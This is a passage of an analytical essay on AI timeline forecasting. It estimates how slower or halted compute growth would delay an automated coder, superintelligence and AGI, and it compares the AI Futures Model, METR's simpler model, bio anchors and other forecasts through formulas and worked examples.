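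Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without compute growth, software progress gradually slows to 30% of its default rate, averaging about 50% over the first 12 years. Training compute, whose growth drove roughly the other half of AI progress, also stops growing. Total progress is therefore about a quarter as fast, which matches the simulation, where about three years of progress take 12 years.

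A halt in 2029 delays the Automated Coder much less because only 1.2 years of progress remain, and the company makes most of that progress while research is still going well. The Automated Coder arrives after 2.2 years instead of 1.2. The missing compute has a much larger effect by the time the company is trying to reach superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives about 3.7 years late in this simulation, and only one year of that delay comes before the Automated Coder.

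### Growth at 1.4-fold instead of zero

Stopping compute growth is a stricter limit than holding spending flat, because compute would still grow under flat spending as hardware got cheaper. The developers haven't published a simulation of 1.4-fold growth, but a simplified version of their reasoning gives a rough estimate.

The following calculation leaves out automation and assumes that, on the default path, software efficiency improves threefold a year while compute grows 2.5-fold, the middle of the model's range. Compute growth raises research effort 1.4-fold a year, and staff growth raises it 1.15-fold. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, it raises research effort 1.14-fold.

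| Compute growth after the change | Automated Coder, if the change comes at the start of 2027 | Automated Coder, if the change comes at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Default path | early 2030 | early 2030 |
| Zero, full simulation | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Zero, simplified calculation | early 2039 | early 2032 |
| 1.4-fold, hiring continues | mid-2032 | late 2030 |
| 1.4-fold, hiring stops | autumn 2033 | early 2031 |

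The simplified calculation reproduces the delay from the 2027 halt almost exactly but overstates the delay from the 2029 halt by nearly a year, probably because AI would be doing much more of the coding by 2029. The last two dates in the right-hand column are therefore probably somewhat late as well.

If compute grows 1.4-fold a year from 2027, the Automated Coder arrives 2.4 years later than in the default path if hiring continues and 3.5 years later if it doesn't. The simulated halt delays it by nine years. If the slower growth starts in 2029 instead, the delay is at most about ten months. The default path already includes a slowdown, and these delays are in addition to it.

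Most of the difference comes from training compute. If hiring stops and compute grows 1.4-fold a year, software progress slows about as much as it does in the simulated halt, where hiring continues. But training runs also keep growing at that rate, which matters a lot once software progress has slowed to a similar pace.

The length of the step to superintelligence is harder to estimate because the simplified calculation leaves out automation and taste. If compute slowed to 1.4-fold growth in 2029, the step should take between 1.33 years, as in the default, and four years, as in the simulated halt. Stopping hiring would matter less at this stage, since AI would already be doing the coding.

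### Cutting compute tenfold

Another analysis by the model's developers, from 2026, considers a lab that loses 90% of its R&D compute. In the median case, the lab takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next as a lab whose compute and staff are frozen at their existing levels, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

To analyse such a sudden cut, the developers had to change how the model calculates effective compute. The original version multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by today's software efficiency. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute for training and then finds a method that is twice as efficient. The original formula immediately doubles its effective compute to 200 units, even though the company has to train with the new method to benefit from it.

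This shortcut causes problems when compute falls. If the cut reduced the total training compute in the formula tenfold, the company's best model would suddenly get worse, even though the company still has it. If the cut left the total unchanged, every new method would still upgrade all past training, and the company would seem to slow by half at most.

The revised version treats training as a flow. If T is the compute used for training each year, effective compute, E, grows by

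dE/dt = T × S.

Better software now makes only new training more productive. The log growth rate of capability is TS/E, so cutting T tenfold immediately makes progress ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers as better software makes each unit of training add more.

The long-run slowdown follows from comparing the reduced lab with the frozen one at the same level of capability. Let K be the size of the cut, f the factor by which research effort falls, and N the number of times slower the reduced lab progresses. Suppose its software is s times as efficient as the frozen lab's was at that level. Since E is the same for both labs and T is K times smaller, the formula for growth gives

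N = K / s.

When training compute is constant, capability eventually grows at the same rate as software efficiency. By the ideas law, that rate is R / S^b. The reduced lab has f times less research effort and has already used up more of the easy ideas, so

N = f × s^b.

Replacing s with K/N gives

N = (f × K^b)^(1/(1+b)).

If ideas hardly get harder to find, b is close to zero and N is close to f. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches K, the full tenfold slowdown, because the lab can't develop better software to make up for its smaller training runs.

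The table applies the formula to a tenfold cut. The first value, a 2.5-fold fall in research effort, matches the developers' estimate for research today. The second, a 4.5-fold fall, follows from the model's original settings when coding labour is so plentiful that only compute limits the number of experiments.

| How quickly ideas get harder to find (b) | Slowdown if research effort falls 2.5-fold | Slowdown if research effort falls 4.5-fold |
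|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 5.9 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 6.7 times |

The simplified calculation of the halts implies that b is about 0.43. If research effort falls 4.5-fold, the formula then gives a 5.7-fold slowdown, close to the published median. In the developers' simulations, a cut two years before the Automated Coder, when human labour still matters more, gave a median slowdown of about fivefold. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast software is improving now.

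The real slowdown could be greater, because the analysis assumes that a lab can always keep training its existing model. Some advances might require training a new model from scratch, which would take ten times as long with a tenth of the compute.

The sixfold figure can't be used as the slowdown factor, k, for growth from price-performance alone, because flat spending doesn't take any chips away. After 2.2 years, a lab whose compute grows 1.4-fold a year would have a tenth of the compute it would have had with fourfold growth. Compared with the model's slower default path, the gap would take about four years to become tenfold. By then the lab would have made progress with much more compute than a lab whose compute was cut tenfold on the first day.

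The flow formula also changes when a slowdown takes effect. A tenfold cut has its greatest effect immediately, while slower growth takes effect gradually. If software kept improving threefold a year and compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, the time needed for a given capability gain would approach its new value with a half-life of about six months. Any later slowdown in software progress would increase that time further.

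### The forecasts moved earlier in 2026

The halt scenarios use a baseline in which an Automated Coder arrives in 2030, but the developers now expect it sooner. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

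In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to set the capability an Automated Coder requires (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They considered time horizons a weak guide because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding.

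Kokotajlo's median estimates show how the uplift method works. He thought AI made engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also thought the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to an Automated Coder in about May 2028. All three methods gave him similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs to each of them himself.

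The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, so software improvements count only after the company has used them in training. This change made very fast progress from an Automated Coder to superintelligence less likely in the model. The halt simulations start from an older forecast and seem to predate this change, so they may underestimate how long that step takes.

The forecasts moved again on 10 November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI assistance now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. Before the study, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

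This is a large change to base on one company's mostly unpublished data. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, AI assistance is speeding up progress by a factor of less than 1.7, and the 2027 date is probably too early.

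Each revision to the forecasts changes how much flat spending would delay these milestones. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year at the end of 2028, the Automated Coder would already exist on Kokotajlo's April forecast, so the slowdown could only delay later milestones. On Lifland's, the Automated Coder would still need 1.5 years of progress, and the simplified calculation gives a delay of about a year. On the November forecast, AI would already have taken over AI research, and even superintelligence might arrive before spending levelled off.

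### How far to trust the parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, for being too complicated and too sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, since time horizon is poorly defined.

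For someone who expects spending to level off after 2028, that parameter could determine whether there is any delay. The August revision reduces this problem by giving uplift the most weight, but estimates of uplift depend heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

One option in the AI Futures Project's original 2025 model made each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. Infinitely many doublings then take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at a minute or a day. After the blogger titotal criticised the model, the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some mistakes but denied that they made the model bad. The main correction would have moved the model's median forecast about nine months later. The newer model extends the horizon trend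 against effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in compute does at least make its forecast later.

Kwa's own model has only eight parameters, with no time horizons and no separate variable for research taste. In it, AI never automates quite all of the research, but the median result has AI able to do 99% of AI R&D by 2032. METR finds that this date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much capability it takes to automate more of the work. Getting a similar result from a much simpler model suggests that the AI Futures Model's dates don't depend on its more elaborate parts, although Kwa took many of his parameter values from existing models, including the AI Futures Model.

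Kwa's result is weak evidence about flat spending, because compute in his model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and still doubles in 2030. Growth then slows gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058, and wouldn't fall to 1.4-fold until about 2052. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI models, and labs run out of new ways to turn resources into better performance. Flat spending would meet only the first of these conditions.

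Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and the developers guessed the rest. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. The model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. If labs on a flat budget also had to stop increasing their spending on data, data could improve more slowly than the model assumes, and the delay would be longer.

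The AI Futures Project also doesn't model AI speeding up chip design and production. Lifland thinks a year of such help might matter, even though new hardware takes longer to develop than new software. Price-performance could then improve faster than 1.4-fold a year just when labs most needed more compute, which would shorten the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The model also omits the possibility that AI researchers could switch to work that needs fewer experiments. Neither change would make the Automated Coder arrive much sooner, since both depend on already having very capable AI.

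## How a slowdown reshapes the odds over dates

The delays calculated so far are for a milestone at a known distance. Nobody knows how far away AGI is, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. Flat spending leaves the earliest dates unchanged, moves the middle ones back somewhat, and moves the latest ones back by many years.

### Reading dates off a compute path

Cotra's biological anchors report set the pattern for this kind of forecast. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. Her first step was to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the brain as proof that some amount is enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she considered six hypotheses about what "training" a brain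 involves. One counts the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the six to get a probability distribution over the compute required.

The second step projects how effective compute will grow as algorithms improve, hardware gets cheaper and willingness to spend rises. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the distribution below that year's effective compute.

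Spending affects only the second step, but it affects every date. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of a leading country's GDP. That is growth of about 32% a year, far slower than spending has grown since her forecast.

Other forecasters expected even less spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, gave a median estimate of $35 million for the most expensive training run up to 2024. Their answers for later years implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years, which is close to flat. GPT-4, which finished its main training in 2022, had already used up about $40 million of hardware and energy.

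Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model uses a scaling law instead of the brain as its basis. It estimates how much compute an AI would need to write scientific text so well that a human judge would have to read a very long passage to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI treats the result as a rough upper limit and shifts the distribution downwards, because there may be ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

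The model starts from a $61 million training run in 2023 and multiplies spending by 2.46 to 3.46 each year. Because spending can't outgrow the economy forever, the model sets a ceiling for one training run of between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output, which in 2023 was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If spending tripled every year, it would reach those amounts between 2028 and 2032. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the world economy, or about 1.9% a year, so the forecast already includes nearly flat spending.

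In the model, the chance of transformative AI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. It rises by about eight percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.4 points a year for the next two decades. The rise slows partly because of the spending ceiling and partly because the model also limits how far algorithms can improve. Epoch AI cautions that these aren't its researchers' overall views, and that models of this type can overstate the chance of very late dates.

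The forecast is also very sensitive to how fast spending grows before it reaches the ceiling. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records an earlier version with a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, and slightly raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. These changes were probably the main reason the median moved to 2029.

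In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, also from 2023, spending depends on what AI can do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wakeup time", when impressive demonstrations convince investors to put in more money. Compute grows at its existing rate before that date and faster afterwards. This is more realistic than a fixed spending path, and it means money and progress tend to speed up or fail together.

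### What later data did to the inputs

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with later data. Both were close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, and the actual rate was about threefold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected. For algorithmic progress, Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

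Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) reruns Davidson's model with effective compute growing 12-fold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. The mean date for full automation of the economy becomes 2030. The date is 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and 2035 in the conservative one. Davidson's own settings put AGI in the early 2040s.

Alexander attributes the earlier date to the corrected growth rates, but Crox also brought it forward by lowering the compute required from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to about 10³², because AI could already do perhaps 1–10% of AI research tasks. Guesses about the requirement matter much more when compute grows slowly. A 10,000-fold reduction brings the date forward by 3.7 years if compute grows 12-fold a year, but by ten years if it grows 2.5-fold.

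Those guesses are the weakest part of the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to reality, and gives reasons to doubt that these do. For example, most of the computation counted in the evolution estimate is done by nematode worms. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

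That defence works for the median but not for the spread. Removing the extreme anchors would leave the median unchanged but eliminate most of the very late dates. Studying a slowdown requires the late part of the distribution to be right, and much of that part comes from the least credible anchors.

### A worked example

This example is illustrative, not a published forecast. Suppose AGI requires between one and a million times today's effective compute, and the requirement is equally likely to fall within each of the six factors of ten in that range. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 factors of ten, so each year of growth covers 18% of the range.

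The median requirement is three factors of ten away, which takes 2.8 years. The 90th percentile is 5.4 factors away, which takes 5.0 years.

If growth slows after two years, effective compute will already have covered 36% of the range, so there is a 36% chance that AGI has already arrived and the slowdown makes no difference. Every later date becomes later still, according to the delay formula. If algorithmic progress keeps its pace, k is 1.73 and each further year covers 10% of the range. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, k is 4.1 and each further year covers 4.4%.

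| Scenario | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.6 years | 2.8 years | 5.0 years | 90% |
| Slowdown, k = 1.73 | 0.6 years | 3.4 years | 7.2 years | 67% |
| Slowdown, k = 4.1 | 0.6 years | 5.2 years | 14.4 years | 49% |
| Equal chances of no slowdown and k = 4.1 | 0.6 years | 3.3 years | 12.1 years | 70% |

At k = 4.1, the median moves back by 2.4 years and the 90th percentile by 9.4. The delay is proportional to how far a date originally fell after the start of the slowdown, which was 0.8 years for the median and three years for the 90th percentile. Adding the same number of years to every part of a forecast would therefore overstate the delay for early dates and understate it for late ones.

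The last row describes someone who thinks a severe slowdown is as likely as no slowdown. This person's median is only six months later than if there were no chance of a slowdown, but their 90th percentile is seven years later. Two forecasters can therefore have similar medians and still disagree a lot about whether AGI could take more than a decade.

The median also depends on the width of the range. If the requirement could be anywhere up to 12 factors of ten away, the median without a slowdown doubles to 5.6 years, and at k = 4.1 it more than triples, from 5.2 years to 16.7.

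### By about 2030 or much later

Some forecasters conclude that AGI will probably either arrive by around 2030 or take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to put so much probability on a single decade, but he changed his mind after deciding that people should spread their uncertainty over factors of ten in effective compute instead of over years. Effective compute is growing so quickly that this decade covers far more of that range than any later one.

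He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together. He added gains from "unhobbling", changes such as giving models tools and longer chains of reasoning. He expected growth of about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the decade. For comparison, Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, provided 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

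Aschenbrenner thought much of this growth could happen only once. Training clusters might cost $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, after which spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. AI chips had improved unusually quickly because designers were specialising them for AI and using less precise numbers, and most of those gains would be used up. Algorithmic progress would slow once most of the available talent was working on it, though he called this the hardest part to predict.

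By his own numbers, k depends heavily on that last step. If compute slows to the pace of Moore's law and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, effective compute grows by 0.6 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year instead of one, so k is only 1.5 to 1.7. If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, k is between 3.3 and 5. His prediction that progress would be several times slower after the early 2030s requires algorithms to slow nearly that much.

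He thought the single most likely year for AGI should be in the second half of this decade, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median. In the worked example, too, the most likely dates fall before the slowdown however severe it is, even when there is a 64% chance that AGI arrives afterwards.

Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a more cautious version of the argument in 2025. He expected that money, electricity, chip production and the supply of researchers would all become constraints between about 2028 and 2032. Either AI would by then be helping enough with research to keep progress going, or progress would slow and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate for the first varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. He also allowed for outcomes in between,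 such as a gradual slowdown that pushed AGI into the early 2030s.

Todd calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew 50% a year instead of threefold. The 14-year figure is about right if the two together grow 50% a year, but if each grows 50%, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leap takes about seven years.

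One objection is that the compute needed for AGI might lie just beyond the level reached when growth slows. Nothing about AGI makes it likely to need either less compute than companies can afford in 2030 or vastly more. If it needed ten times what they can afford then, AGI would arrive 1.6 years after the slowdown began if k = 1.73, or 3.8 years after if k = 4.1.

Progress still accumulates during a slowdown. In the mild case, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or nearly two million-fold in a decade. In the severe case, it grows about 400-fold in a decade, as much as it did in the 2.4 years before the slowdown. AI would develop more slowly than it has so far, but still quickly compared with most technologies.

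The worked example shows how far these objections go.

| When AGI arrives | k = 1.73 | k = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 36% | 36% |
| In the first five years of the slowdown | 52% | 22% |
| Later | 12% | 42% |

"Soon or much later" is a fair description when k = 4.1, although more than a fifth of the probability falls in between. It is wrong when k = 1.73, because the years just after the slowdown are then the most likely of the three periods. The claim therefore depends on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. The weaker claim that the chance of AGI in a given year will fall once spending levels off holds in both cases, unless AI takes over enough of the research.

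### Why spending stopped

So far the example treats the slowdown as unrelated to how hard AGI is to build. But spending would most likely stop growing because AI had not earned enough to justify a further increase. An AI that was close to doing most people's jobs would probably be earning a great deal, so weak revenue is evidence that AGI is still far off. A forecaster who sees spending level off for this reason therefore has two reasons to expect AGI later: compute will grow more slowly, and AGI probably needs more of it.

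The earlier example can show how large the second update could be. If AGI hasn't arrived when growth slows, the requirement is somewhere in the remaining 3.8 factors of ten. If investors are also three times as likely to have given up when the requirement is in the upper half of that range as when it is in the lower half, there is a 75% chance that it is in the upper half. The figure of three is invented. The table shows the median wait for AGI, counted from the start of the slowdown, under this explanation for the slowdown and two others.

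| Why compute growth slowed | Median wait at k = 1.73 | Median wait at k = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI earned too little (upper half three times as likely) | 4.1 years | 9.8 years |
| Chips or power ran short (no evidence either way) | 3.1 years | 7.3 years |
| Alarm about AI's abilities (lower half three times as likely) | 2.1 years | 4.9 years |

Without any slowdown, the median wait would be 1.8 years. If revenue fails and k = 4.1, slower compute adds 5.5 years to that wait, and the evidence about the requirement adds another 2.5.

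A shortage of chips or electricity, by contrast, is at most weak evidence that AGI is far away, and might be evidence that it is near. Shortages occur when companies want to buy more than suppliers can provide, which usually means that AI is selling well.

Deliberate restraint could even lower estimates of how much more compute AGI needs, because governments or companies would be most likely to hold back if AI had become frighteningly capable, and that is more likely if AGI requires relatively little compute. However, restraint might also limit research, which would make the slowdown more severe, and it could end suddenly if those governments or companies changed their minds.

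The strength of the second update depends on how closely revenue follows capability. Businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so AI sales might lag far behind what AI can do. The spending could also stop for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a banking crisis or a rise in interest rates. With both financing and chip supply tightening in late 2026, a slowdown might well have several causes.

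Some forecasters already take AI revenue into account. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it at most doubled, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the start of 2026 and May, which points towards earlier dates.

The project also extrapolates revenue directly. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in early 2038. The project gives this method limited weight because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

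An overall AGI forecast already includes some futures in which AI disappoints investors, and these contribute many of its late dates. Learning that spending has stopped rising makes those futures more likely, and a forecaster has to avoid counting that evidence twice. If spending instead keeps rising through 2029 because AI earns enough to pay for it, forecasters should expect AGI sooner, both because training compute will grow faster and because AI is not disappointing investors.

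### The late end of current forecasts

Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder has the lopsided shape that a slowdown produces. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The probability rises by an average of eight percentage points a year between the first two dates, but by less than one point a year between the last two.

Slower compute growth can explain only part of this drop. Even at k = 4.1, it would cut the yearly chance to about a quarter of its earlier level, while Lifland's falls to about a tenth on average. His model, which already includes slower compute growth, put the 90th percentile at 2062, and he moved it to 2085 to allow for the model's possible mistakes and omissions. Much of the late end of his forecast therefore reflects doubt about whether the model works.

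In a forecast from the same month, Kokotajlo put much less probability on late dates, with a 6% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived in 2050. His median for the Automated Coder was only two or three years earlier than Lifland's, so they disagree far more about how long AGI would take if progress disappoints than about when it is most likely to arrive. Kokotajlo also suspects that if AGI takes a long time, the step to superintelligence would be very fast, because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

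The medians moved earlier during 2026, as described above, but published medians give little information about the late dates that flat spending would affect most. Forecasts also differ in whether they specify a compute path. Kwa's model does, but the headline dates that Lifland and his colleagues gave in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's dates, don't specify what happens if the money runs out. Those dates are so early, though, that a lack of money would have little time to affect them.

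Prediction markets are harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project cites an aggregate of forecasts from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The aggregate has no stated compute assumption. Participants have presumably already made some allowance for a fall in spending, so pushing the date back further would count that fall twice. A forecast with an explicit compute path avoids this problem because anyone who expects flat spending can replace the path and recalculate the dates.
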